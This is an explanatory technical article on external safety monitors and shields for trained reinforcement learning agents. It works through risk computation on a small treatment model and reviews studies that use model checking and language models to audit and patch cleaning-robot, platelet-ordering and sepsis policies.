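# External safety monitors for trained reinforcement learning agents: detecting failures, explaining them and substituting safer actions

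## What an external safety monitor does, with a small worked example

An external safety monitor is a separate system that judges whether a trained reinforcement learning agent's next action carries too high a risk of a forbidden outcome, such as a collision or an empty battery. Some monitors also explain the danger, and some replace the agent's action with a different one. The monitor does not change the decision rule the agent learned in training. Engineers use monitors because a rule that performs well on average can still fail badly in particular situations, and because the rule is usually encoded in a neural network, which is hard to interpret.

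### Reward and safety

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the basic loop. At each time step, the learner, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions that collects as much total reward as the agent can find. Once training has ended and the mapping no longer changes, it is a trained policy. The method suits tasks such as chess, where it is easy to state the goal but not how to reach it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, manufacturing, trading and health care among its applications.

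Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish four senses of "safe" in this field: performing consistently, staying within set constraints, pursuing the objective people actually have, and accepting human intervention. Monitors mostly deal with the second. Someone writes down a requirement, such as "never run out of battery", and a safety violation occurs when the agent reaches a state that the requirement forbids.

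An agent can earn a high reward and still commit frequent violations. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The reward function rewarded delivery and penalized crashes and every step. The drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building, even though crashes were penalized from the start. Drones trained with a filter that tolerated a small risk ended with a higher reward, so the risky route was not the best one even by the reward function's own measure. Violations may therefore occur because the reward function makes danger worthwhile or because training settles on a poor policy.

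Other experiments that score reward and safety separately show the same gap. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a set of test tasks built on the video game Doom. In one task, the agent earns reward for descending into a cave, and it can either take the staircase or leap to the bottom and suffer heavy fall damage. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in navigation tasks from another test suite, PCPO and IPO, two algorithms designed to respect a safety limit, earned better returns but never found a policy that stayed within the limit. Training on task reward can also make an agent less safe. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a policy working under restricted permissions completed its task safely in 72.9% of attempts before such training and in 25.0% afterwards, even though it had received the rules.

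### From a policy to a probability

To put a number on danger, a monitor needs some account of what follows from each action. The most exact account is an environment model in the form of a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in them, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In symbols the process is

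M = (S, s₀, Act, Tr, rew, AP, L)

where S is the set of states, s₀ the state in which every run begins and Act the set of actions. Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and rew(s, a) is the reward. The function L attaches labels from a list AP, such as "survival" or "death", to the states.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, prints a miniature process of this kind to introduce the notation. It has four states. States 2 and 3 are final and carry the labels "survival" and "death". The rest fits into three lines:

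- In state 0, action a0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to survival with probability 0.3.
- In state 0, action a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6.
- In state 1 only a0 is available; it leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2.

The numbers do not come from a real treatment. A second paper, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), is about ordering blood platelets and uses the same four states with the labels "goal" and "empty".

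A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. A policy, written π, closes it by naming one action π(s) for each state. With the policy in place nothing remains but chance, and the result is a random process called the induced Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are

Tr^π(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′).

On this chain one can ask for a reachability probability: the chance that a run ever arrives in a state with a given label. P(◇ death) is the probability of eventually reaching death, the diamond standing for "eventually". Write x(s) for this probability when the run starts in state s. Then x(s) is 1 if s has the label "death" and 0 if no path leads from s to death. In every other state it is the average over the next states,

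x(s) = Σ Tr^π(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′.

Model checking means solving such equations with a program, which gives the exact probability for the model where test runs would give an estimate.

In the treatment model, if a policy begins with a0, the patient can die only after reaching state 1, so P(◇ death) is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If it begins with a1, the patient dies immediately with probability 0.6 or after reaching state 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so P(◇ death) is 0.68.

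| First action | P(◇ death) | P(◇ survival) | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| a1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.4 |

The last column shows how a policy might come to prefer a1. Gross's model gives a reward of 1 for survival, and a policy that has learned this reward well begins with a0. Suppose a designer who wants short treatments instead subtracts one point for every step. Then a1 is the better choice, averaging 1.4 steps against 1.7 for a0, because most patients given a1 die at the first step. A policy trained on this reward earns the highest reward available and has a 68% chance of a safety violation.

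Suppose the hospital also attaches a monitor that intervenes when an action's risk is above a threshold of 0.2. It blocks a1 in state 0 and substitutes a0.

This verdict depends on several choices, one of which is how far ahead the monitor looks. The death risk of a0 is zero over one step but 0.14 over two. Looking ahead without limit is also a problem in tasks that never end because, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, an event with a small chance at every moment will eventually happen with probability one. They therefore often count violations only within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

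The choice of threshold also matters. State 1 has a risk of exactly 0.2, so the monitor does not intervene there. At a threshold of 0.15, it would still allow a0 in state 0, but seven times out of ten this would lead to a state whose only action is forbidden. For such states, Könighofer and colleagues suggest falling back on either a fixed action, such as braking, or the least dangerous action left. A threshold can also be too strict to be useful. When their drone trained under a limit of zero risk over 20 steps, it flew all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward. Limits of 0.03 and 0.05 let it pass between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls.

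The risk of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. The induced Markov chain assumes that the agent keeps following its policy. Könighofer and colleagues instead assume that it will act as safely as possible from then on. This permits more actions and can be too lenient, because an agent may take a small permitted risk at every step and exceed the limit over the whole run. In the treatment model both assumptions give 0.14, since the agent has no choice to make in state 1. In a larger model the results can differ widely, so a risk figure is hard to interpret without knowing which assumption it uses.

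### Three jobs, before use or during it

The monitor in the example detects that a1 is too risky in state 0, may explain why, and substitutes a0. A monitor can do any one of these without the others.

An alarm or a log file provides only detection. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues) distinguishes monitors that collect data from those that check whether a property holds and those that enforce it. In the paper's system, a designer can set a monitor to detect a violation and lower the agent's reward for it without blocking the action.

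Shields, which are monitors that list the permitted actions for each state and block the rest, commonly substitute actions without explaining why. An algorithm derives these lists from a model, and Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often find the shield's decisions as hard to interpret as the policy's. Substitution can also occur without detection. In the platelet study, Gross replaced medium-large orders with smaller ones to see how the risk of shortage would change, though nothing had marked those orders as dangerous.

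Explanation can also be done on its own. Gross removed the inputs of a sepsis policy one at a time and measured how far the survival probability fell. The policy depended mainly on the fluid dose of the previous four hours. This is useful to know, but it doesn't identify dangerous states or supply better actions.

Choosing a substitute action is easy in the example because state 0 has only one alternative, but it is harder when there are several. Mallozzi and colleagues let the designer fix an action in advance or ask the agent for another proposal. Könighofer and colleagues mention using the agent's second-ranked action or one similar to the original. Other systems hand control to a backup policy, a second controller built only for safety.

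A monitor can work before the policy is deployed or while it runs. In offline use, an engineer audits the finished policy and stores the corrections. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, do all three jobs offline: a model checker finds the actions that lead straight to a violation, a language model explains each one and proposes another, and the researchers then rebuild the induced Markov chain with the new actions and recompute the risk. The result is a patched policy, which consists of the unchanged trained policy and a list of overrides. For the treatment model, the list has a single entry, "in state 0 use a0", and the risk falls from 0.68 to 0.14. The risk must be recomputed because a new action can take the agent into states that the original policy never reached. COOL-MC, the tool behind these studies, builds only the states that the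 policy can reach, so the first audit does not cover the others.

At runtime, the monitor sits between the policy and the environment and checks each proposed action before the agent executes it. Mallozzi and colleagues tested such a monitor on a learning agent in 150 randomly generated grid worlds with water, doors and light switches, and it blocked every violation of the rules they had written. This result assumes that the agent perceives the grid correctly, and they ran the monitor only during training. A runtime monitor does not have to enumerate every state in advance, but it has to finish each check within one time step. Many shields combine the two approaches by doing the heavy computation beforehand and only looking up the answer during operation.

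### What an explanation can answer

A request to "explain the intervention" is ambiguous. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists questions that people ask automated planners, including why the planner did something, why it did not do something else, and why its proposal is more efficient, safer or cheaper than the alternative. It warns against answers that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal". "Blocked because unsafe" is the same kind of answer. For a monitor, it helps to distinguish three questions, each of which has a different answer in the treatment example.

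To explain the danger, the monitor could report, "Action a1 in state 0 leads to death at once in 60 cases out of 100 and later in another 8. The limit is 20." The danger comes from the action rather than the state, since state 0 has a risk of only 0.14 when the agent chooses well. In state 1, the risk is 0.2 whichever action the agent takes, so an explanation that blamed the policy for a death there would be wrong.

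The monitor can explain the policy's choice of a1 by the step penalty: training subtracted one point for each step, and a1 ends treatment after 1.4 steps on average, compared with 1.7 for a0. To give this explanation, the monitor needs the reward function as well as the transition probabilities. The explanation is still a hypothesis about the network. The policy may have picked a1 for some accidental reason that happens to agree with the reward, and only a test of the policy itself, such as removing its inputs, can show which reason is correct.

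The third question is why the substitute is better. The monitor's answer is "With a0, 14 patients in 100 die instead of 68. Treatment takes 0.3 steps longer on average." This is a counterfactual explanation because it compares the outcome of the action the policy was about to take with the outcome of another action. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that "why" questions often have the contrastive form "Why A rather than B?", even when the speaker leaves B unsaid. Fox and colleagues add that the comparison depends on the measure. Measured by the number of steps, a1 is still better, so an operator who cares about short treatments might switch the monitor off if the explanation leaves out the measure.

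### Overriding the policy or changing it

The alternative to any external monitor is to repair the policy itself by further training, for instance with a penalty for unsafe actions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that policies that take over near danger are especially useful where the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best behaviour overall. A monitor that overrides the agent only has to recognise that boundary. It leaves the agent's policy alone wherever it detects no danger, so performance there does not change. Further training does not guarantee safety, because an agent penalised for unsafe actions may still choose them later, as Könighofer and colleagues stress.

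Their own guarantees hold only relative to the environment model, however, and the treatment example shows the effect of an error in that model. Let q be the true probability of death from state 1, which the model sets at 0.2. Then a0 has a risk of 0.7q and a1 a risk of 0.6 + 0.4q. Action a0 is safer for every value of q, so replacing a1 with a0 still reduces the risk. But once q exceeds about 0.29, the risk of a0 is also above the limit of 0.2, and the monitor still allows it.

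Further training can work well when it has a reliable signal of violations to learn from. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, the share of tasks completed safely fell to 25.0% under task reward alone, but reached 91.7% when training also subtracted a penalty for violations. The treatment policy would probably improve too if the designer restored the reward for survival and retrained it. But retraining can change the policy's choice in any state, so an audit of the old policy no longer covers the new one. An override changes only the action in state 0, but it has to stay in place as long as the policy is in use, because the policy will keep proposing a1.

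## A model checker and a language model correct a cleaning robot

Gross and Spieker's simulated cleaning robot has nine actions to choose from, whereas the treatment model offered a single alternative to the dangerous action. Their offline method needs an exact environment model and uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to choose the alternative.

### The robot and its policy

The robot moves between rooms and cleans them while avoiding collisions and saving energy. A state records two dirt levels, the battery level, how slippery the floor is and whether the room is blocked. The robot can go to the next room, idle, charge in two ways, lower either dirt level in two ways, or use an all-purpose clean. A run ends when the robot collides, runs out of energy or cleans a room that is already clean. Gross and Spieker used a private environment so that GPT-4 Turbo could not have seen it in training.

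The reward function gives the robot 20 points times the dirt level for cleaning, 20 for changing rooms correctly and 10 for idling when the floor is slippery and the room is not blocked. It also gives 10 points for starting to charge, but only when the battery is at level 2 or below, so the robot has an incentive to let the battery run low. No reward is negative, so a robot with an empty battery loses only the rewards it could have received later.

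Gross and Spieker trained the policy with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The network had four hidden layers of 512 neurons. After training, the policy earned an average reward of 67.8 over 100 runs. It also had a 60% chance of running out of energy.

### From reachable states to overrides

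COOL-MC first builds the induced Markov chain. It starts in the initial state, gets the policy's action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result can be much smaller than the full model. In the 2022 paper that introduced the tool, Gross and three co-authors describe a taxi task with 8,576 states, of which their trained policy reached 252. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy reached 1,000,000 of 1,077,628 states, but the number of transitions fell from about 119 million to 29 million. Storm, the model checker, ran out of memory on the full model but could check the induced chain, which took 3,106 seconds to build and 226 to check. On a 12 × 12 grid, the check failed even for the induced chain.

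COOL-MC uses only the network's chosen action, so it works with a network of any design. The number of states and transitions limits the method.

Storm then computes the probability of a violation from the equations given earlier for the induced chain. The program extracts every reachable state in which the policy's action can lead directly to a violation, however low the probability. In the treatment model, a policy that begins with a1 would produce two entries: a1 in state 0, and a0 in state 1, where there is no other action to suggest.

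For each entry, GPT-4 Turbo receives a description of the environment and the available actions, followed by the state, the policy's action, the resulting state and the probability of that result. It then has to explain what went wrong. In a simplified example from the paper, the dirt level is 3, the room is not blocked, and the robot moves on to the next room. The run then ends, which is marked by a dirt level of −1. GPT-4 Turbo answered that the robot had left a dirty room that nobody was looking after, when it could have cleaned instead.

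A program reads the suggested action from the answer and forces the policy to take that action whenever it is in that state. Only 1 of 99 answers had a formatting problem. COOL-MC then builds a new induced chain with the overrides in place, and Storm computes the risk again. The procedure ends without searching the new chain for further mistakes.

The explanations deal with the danger, the first of the three questions a monitor might answer. They cannot show why the policy preferred to leave the dirty room, because the prompt contains none of the network's reward estimates. The sample answer also gives no figure for how much safer cleaning would be, and the second check produces one only for all the overrides together.

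### What the overrides achieved

Gross and Spieker tried two kinds of prompt, one describing the environment in ordinary English and the other containing its code in PRISM, the modelling language that Storm reads. They compared both with a simple rule that always takes the action with the policy's second-highest reward estimate. The table gives the probability of each forbidden outcome.

| Forbidden outcome | Original policy | GPT-4 Turbo, English description | GPT-4 Turbo, PRISM code | Second choice |
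|---|---|---|---|---|
| No energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Wrong charge | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Wrong room switch | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Wrong idle | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The original policy was already fairly safe in three of the four rows, and in those the second choice did exactly as well as GPT-4 Turbo with the English description. The case for using a language model to choose actions therefore depends on the battery row, where the language model cut the risk by about a third and the second choice increased it. Even after the repair, the robot ran out of energy in four runs out of ten.

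Gross and Spieker write that the PRISM prompt gave poor results, perhaps because language models see more ordinary language than PRISM code in training. Their table shows poor results only for wrong idling, where the risk was 0.050 with the PRISM prompt and 0.023 with the English one. The two prompts tied for wrong charging and wrong room switches, and the PRISM prompt was only 0.016 worse for the battery.

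The wording of the English description mattered far more. The table uses one generic description for all four outcomes. When Gross and Spieker wrote a description specifically for the battery problem, the risk fell by 0.141 to 0.265, a change almost nine times the difference between English and PRISM. This sensitivity to wording makes the method harder to use, since an engineer can't know in advance which description will work. But Storm can compare the results afterwards, so an engineer could reasonably try several descriptions and keep the safest set of overrides.

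### How a safer next step can raise the total risk

The second-choice rule comes from research on explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) wanted to help laypeople understand an agent's preferences. Their tool, COViz, makes a simulated car on a motorway take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for another seven steps. The viewer sees this path next to the one the car actually took. The researchers chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative contrast for non-experts, and they did not propose it as a repair.

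There is little reason to expect the second choice to be safe. The network ranks actions by expected reward, and if its estimate for the first choice is wrong about the battery, its estimate for the second may well be too.

The total risk went up even though every override replaces an action that could lead directly to a violation. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the battery is nearly empty and the policy's first choice is to clean. Cleaning empties the battery with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot finishes its run safely. The second choice is to idle, which never empties the battery immediately but leads to a state where the policy sets off for the next room and runs out of energy with probability 0.9. Replacing cleaning with idling reduces the risk over the next step from 0.5 to 0 but raises the risk over the whole run from 0.5 to 0.9. The list has no override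 for that later state if the original policy never reached it.

A simple test would catch this. Let x(s) be the risk from state s under the original policy. The risk of taking action b once and then returning to the original policy is

x(s, b) = Σ Tr(s, b, s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′.

If x(s, b) is no greater than x(s) in every state with an override, then the patched policy is at least as safe as the original, however the overrides interact. Using an override once does not increase the risk, and neither does using one again at each later opportunity. In the invented example, x(s, b) is 0.9 and x(s) is 0.5, so idling fails the test.

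At least one second choice must therefore have been riskier than the action it replaced, since individually good replacements could not have combined to cause the increase from 0.603 to 0.660. The same is true of the PRISM prompt's overrides for wrong idling. Gross and Spieker's second check shows that the total went up, but not which override was responsible. Testing each suggestion separately would show this, although COOL-MC would first have to add the states that the suggested actions lead to.

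### Mistakes that happen earlier

Gross and Spieker acknowledge that their method is meant for problems that the agent can still fix one state before the violation. A wrong room switch is such a problem, because the robot breaks the rule by leaving the room and can avoid this by choosing another action in the same state. All three methods reduced the risk of a wrong switch to zero.

An empty battery usually results from several decisions. By the last step, the robot may only be able to use up the remaining energy or put off the problem. The useful correction may have been to charge a few steps earlier, but the program does not extract that earlier state because the robot's action there did not lead directly to the violation.

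The same problem appears in the treatment model if state 0 has a third action, a2, which leads to survival with probability 0.9 and to state 1 with probability 0.1. A policy that begins with a0 has a death risk of 0.14, while a2 would reduce it to 0.02. Gross and Spieker's program would miss this better choice in state 0 because it would extract only state 1, where the patient can die at the next step and no alternative exists. Repeating the procedure would not help, since it would extract the same state each time. The program could find the better action by comparing x(s, b) with x(s) in every reachable state instead of only in the last one before a violation.

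It is not clear how much of the remaining battery risk comes from acting too late. The more specific description lowered the risk to 0.265 with the same one-step method, so much of the 0.406 must have come from poor suggestions. Gross and Spieker could have settled the question by using Storm to compute the lowest risk any policy can achieve in this environment, but they do not report that number. A minimum close to 0.265 would mean the better prompt left little to improve, but if the minimum is close to zero, the patched robot is still much more dangerous than it needs to be.

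### Whether the language model is needed

The same environment model that Storm uses to find the mistakes can also supply the corrections. The lowest achievable risk from each state satisfies

x_min(s) = min over a of Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x_min(s′),

where x_min is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 in a state from which the agent can avoid violations for certain. An action that attains the minimum is a natural substitute. Storm can do this already: Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give a tutorial that runs from building a Markov decision process to extracting a policy from it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model, computes the risk of every state-action pair once before training, and then hides the unsafe actions from the agent at each step.

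There are two possible reasons to still ask a language model. First, computing x_min involves every action, including those the policy would never choose, and the 10 × 10 collision task shows that the full model can be too large even when the induced chain is not. A language model can suggest an action without this computation. Second, the safest action may be useless for the task. A robot that minimises its risk of an empty battery might spend its time charging. The description given to GPT-4 Turbo includes the robot's cleaning task, so it might choose a substitute that also does some cleaning. But Gross and Spieker do not report how much reward the patched policies earned, so there is no evidence that it did. A shield can also address this problem by permitting every action below a risk threshold and letting the policy choose among them.

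In an environment as small as the cleaning robot's, then, the language model mainly adds explanations, and there is little evidence of their quality. Gross and Spieker reviewed the first 44 explanations for the battery problem and judged about three quarters of them correct, counting an explanation as correct only if both it and the proposed action were sensible. They concede that this standard may be subjective. They were also judging their own system, and they did not test whether the explanations helped anyone else understand the robot. About eleven of the 44 explanations failed, and nothing in the procedure keeps a bad suggestion out of the patched policy.

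It would be safer to compute the substitute action and its risk with Storm and use the language model only to describe the comparison. A mistake by the language model could then mislead a reader but could not change what the robot does.

### Later work with language models

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. None of the later studies reruns the cleaning-robot experiment with a newer one, but several examine parts of the method.

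*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a September 2026 workshop paper by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, including Gross and Spieker, examines how well language models explain agents' failures. The team collected 91 failures by trained policies in two well-known test environments: Frozen Lake, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and Lunar Lander. They then had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explain each failure. GPT-5 scored highest on most measures and Llama 3.2 lowest. Short prompts worked better than prompts that included the full documentation of the environment, mainly because the answers were more concise and followed the instructions more closely. This is compatible with the 2024 result, in which the description that worked best was more specific to the problem, because a prompt can include relevant detail without being long.

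The researchers also tested whether the models were relying on memories of these environments. When they removed the name Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the numbers in each state, the explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, though they remained fluent and often seemed more helpful. DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. The researchers consider this disguise too mild to rule out memory completely. GPT-5 also produced the scores and may favour its own answers, although one author read all the explanations and found the scoring mostly reliable. The result supports Gross and Spieker's decision to use a private environment. It also suggests that explanations may look better in a familiar test environment than in a company's own warehouse.

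Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to find the mistakes as well. They gave GPT-4o written accounts of a policy's past runs and asked it to pick out the states that mattered most for future reward and suggest better actions. Their system stores the suggestions in a lookup table, much like a list of overrides, but uses them to train the policy further. In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk quickly without falling, the average reward rose from 3,640 to 3,804 with the suggested actions, and to 4,206 when GPT-4o also provided extra rewards during training. Tan and colleagues measured reward, not the probability of a fall, so the study does not show whether the suggestions made the robot safer. The method needs no model checker, but without an environment model there was also no exact check on the states GPT-4o had missed.

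*TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users ask more kinds of questions. Besides asking why the agent did not take another action at a particular moment, they can ask what would have happened if it had behaved more cautiously, or if a simple on-off controller had replaced it. Questions about overall behavior suit the battery problem better than questions about a single step.

A language model would not necessarily do better than the trained policy if it made every decision itself. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used COOL-MC and Storm to check open language models that chose each move in small tasks, including one in which a taxi had to avoid running out of fuel. The models generally did worse than policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. GPT-4 Turbo had an easier job in the cleaning-robot experiment because the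 prompt identified a particular action and showed the bad result.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) develops the 2024 method most directly, by sending Storm's result back to the language model. The language model writes all the weights of a small policy network, and Storm checks the policy. If it fails the safety requirement, the next prompt includes the probability that Storm computed, along with sample states and the network's actions in them. The language model then edits the weights, and Storm checks the policy again. Gross also compares each policy with the best probability that any policy could achieve, a benchmark missing from the 2024 study. Because the language model writes and changes the policy itself, this method does not use an external monitor.

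With two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the first network reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs across three environments. The prompts contained PRISM code and a short description, so the poor result that Gross and Spieker reported for PRISM may have been due to a weakness of GPT-4 Turbo. Because the first attempts were already optimal, these runs provide little evidence about whether the feedback helps. The evidence that it does comes from a harder test, in which the policy had to maintain a fuel reserve. In one of six runs, the language model edited the network to more closely match the known optimal actions for a set of states. The network then chose an optimal action in 98.4% of those states but no longer met the safety requirement. One round of feedback from Storm was enough to correct it.

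## Testing replacement decisions in a blood bank and an intensive care model

In the cleaning-robot experiment, GPT-4 Turbo proposed the new actions and Storm computed their effect. A person can also propose the actions, as Gross did using COOL-MC in the 2026 study of a policy that orders blood platelets. Related studies of sepsis treatment and bridge maintenance mainly examine what information the policies rely on.

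### A policy that orders platelets

Hospitals give platelets to patients with conditions such as cancer or bleeding. Donated platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank has to throw some away if it orders too many, but patients may go without treatment if it orders too few. Gross based the environment model on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands with a demand of about 144 packs a week. One unit in the model stands for four packs.

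A state consists of eight numbers. They give the day of the week, which half of the day it is, the size of any order on its way, and the number of units with each of one to five days of shelf life left. In the first half of the day, the policy orders between 0 and 30 units. Stock and order together must not exceed 30, and the bank cannot order at weekends. In the second half, random demand arrives, averaging from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The bank issues its oldest units first and discards any that expire, and the order arrives as fresh stock for the next morning. The penalty is 5 points for each unit of unmet demand and 1 point for each expired unit.

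Gross trained a neural network on these penalties with proximal policy optimization, a common method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Over 200 steps, or 100 days, the trained policy had a 2.9% chance of running out of stock and a 1.05% chance of filling the store completely.

Storm could also search the full model, which has 1,684,220 states compared with 5,209 in the induced chain. The lowest achievable risk of running out was about 3 in 10 billion, and the store never had to fill up. Almost all of the trained policy's risk was avoidable in the model, although a policy with the lowest risk may also waste many platelets. A more detailed model might be too large for this comparison. Counting single packs, for example, would give each of the five stock levels 121 possible values instead of 31.

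### What counts as running out

These figures depend on how Gross defined the two events. The store is "empty" when it holds no units. Each order arrives in the same step that the bank meets the day's demand, so the store can become empty only after a day when the policy ordered nothing. Suppose hospitals ask for 15 units when the bank holds 10 and has another 12 on order. Five units of demand go unmet, but the store holds 12 units the next morning and does not count as empty. The chance that some patient goes without platelets could therefore be much higher than 2.9%.

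The other event, a full store, is a poor measure of waste. Gross treats it as potential waste, but the limit on stock plus orders means that the store can fill up only after a day with no demand, while units can expire every week in a half-empty store. The penalty function counts missing and expired units, so reporting the expected number of each would have made the audit more useful.

Gross also examined how often the store runs out without warning. In 1.5% of runs, stock stayed at 5 units or more until it dropped straight to zero. An alarm set to go off below 5 units would therefore miss about half of the runs in which the store ran out. In the other half, stock had fallen below 5 earlier, which Gross counts as advance notice for a human operator. But this half includes runs in which stock ran low, recovered, and ran out weeks later without a new warning, so the share with a useful warning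 may be smaller.

### Replacing one order size with another

Engineers can test a substitute action with a method called counterfactual action replacement. They pick one of the policy's actions and a substitute for it. COOL-MC then makes the policy take the substitute in every state where it would have taken the original, and Storm recomputes the risks as it did for the cleaning robot.

The policy ordered 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states. Gross replaced each of these orders with an order of 6, which lowered the risk of running out only from 0.029 to 0.0287 and the risk of a full store from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when there is already enough stock for a smaller order to suffice.

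Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. The policy still makes every other decision, so it may compensate for a small order by placing a larger one the next day. The policy may also rarely visit the affected states, since 11.8% is a share of states, not of days. These shares can differ widely. In the sepsis study, for example, the policy gives maximum fluids without blood-pressure drugs in 20.4% of states, but 54.1% of patients reach such a state. The definition of "empty" also matters. The store cannot be empty on the morning after an order of either 6 or 14, so a smaller order could leave more demand unmet with hardly any effect on the reported risk.

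The total could also hide opposite effects in different states. Comparing x(s, b) with x(s), as described for the cleaning robot, would reveal them.

Action replacement addresses the third question about an intervention, why the substitute is better. Here the substitute is about as good by the two chosen measures, and orders of 14 are probably not the source of the avoidable risk. Increasing Friday's order, which has to last until Monday's order arrives on Tuesday morning, would be a more promising test. Gross also mentions testing a larger storage capacity, but the paper reports no result for it.

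### Which information the policy uses

Feature pruning measures how much the policy's safety depends on one input. COOL-MC sets all the connections from that input into the network to zero, and Storm recomputes the risk. Gross and Spieker (2024) introduced the method in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In a collision-avoidance task, removing the x-coordinate input reduced the chance of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25. Removing a passenger's x-coordinate from a taxi policy did not change its chance of completing two jobs.

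In the platelet policy, removing the input for the number of freshest units raised the risk of running out by 1,048%, from 0.029 to about 0.33. Removing the input for the oldest units had the largest effect on the risk of a full store, raising it by 37%. Removing the pending order changed neither risk. Gross suggests that the policy had learned to infer the information it needed from the stock levels. A simpler explanation is that the previous order has already arrived as fresh stock by the time the policy chooses, so the input adds no new information.

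Pruning results can be hard to interpret because zero is also a meaningful value. Pruning the policy's input for fresh units raised the risk of running out more than elevenfold, even though a policy that acts as if there were no fresh units should place larger orders and have fewer shortages. One possible cause is the storage limit. In the bridge study, the simulator replaces a forbidden action with the first permitted one. If the platelet simulator does the same, it replaces an order that is too large with an order of zero.

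To measure permutation importance, COOL-MC leaves the network intact and shuffles the values of one input across the reachable states, keeping the other inputs fixed, to see whether the policy's action changes. It then labels each state with the input whose shuffling changes the action most often. Storm can use these labels to calculate, for example, the probability of reaching a Friday on which the day of the week is not the main influence on the action.

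The two methods can disagree because permutation measures changes in the action, while pruning, as used here, measures changes in risk. On average, the platelet policy takes about 9.5 steps to reach a state where the pending order is the most important input, even though removing that input had no effect on either risk. Permutation can also produce combinations of values that never occur in a real run. Both methods partly explain why the policy chose an action by identifying the inputs that influence it, but they do not explain why training gave those inputs their influence.

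Action labelling attaches the policy's chosen action to each state so that Storm can calculate when and how often the policy uses it. Most order sizes appear early in a run, but the first order of 19 units comes after about 400 million steps on average, and the policy never uses six or seven of the sizes (the paper gives both numbers). Action labelling could also help explain a danger by showing which orders tend to precede an empty store, but Gross does not report that calculation.

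### An optimal sepsis policy with a possible weakness

The sepsis study shows why examining a policy's inputs can be worthwhile even when its results are perfect. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the environment model, *ICU-Sepsis*, from the records of about 17,000 patients. They divided treatment into four-hour periods and grouped similar patient conditions into about 700 states, each described by 47 values such as vital signs, laboratory results and recent doses. The 25 actions combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The survival probability is 0.78 with treatments chosen at random and 0.88 with the best policy.

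Gross first trained a network to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a shield that replaced any suboptimal action. The finished policy had a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in the model. The worst possible policy would reach 0.633. No override could improve the finished policy's survival probability, so an audit based on survival alone would find nothing to correct.

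Permutation importance ranked the previous fluid dose as the most important input in 93.4% of states, confirming the pruning result. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose without responding enough to the patient's condition.

Verification could not reveal this because the induced chain depends only on which action the policy takes in each state, not on why it takes it. For example, suppose a model has only two states. In one, patients have low blood pressure and have received little fluid, and the best action is to give more. In the other, patients have normal blood pressure and have received a lot of fluid, and the best action is to stop. A policy that uses only blood pressure and one that uses only the previous dose can take the same actions in both states, so Storm computes the same survival probability for each. The policies would act differently for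 a patient whose blood pressure was still low after a lot of fluid, but the model has no state for such a patient.

The real model has the same limitation on a larger scale, because each state has one fixed set of 47 values, the average of the patient conditions grouped there. The previous dose therefore always appears with the same blood pressure, laboratory results and other values. Gross did not test the policy on new combinations of these values, so it is uncertain how badly the policy would treat patients who have them. Relying on the previous dose may be partly reasonable, since doctors presumably chose the recorded doses based on their patients' condition.

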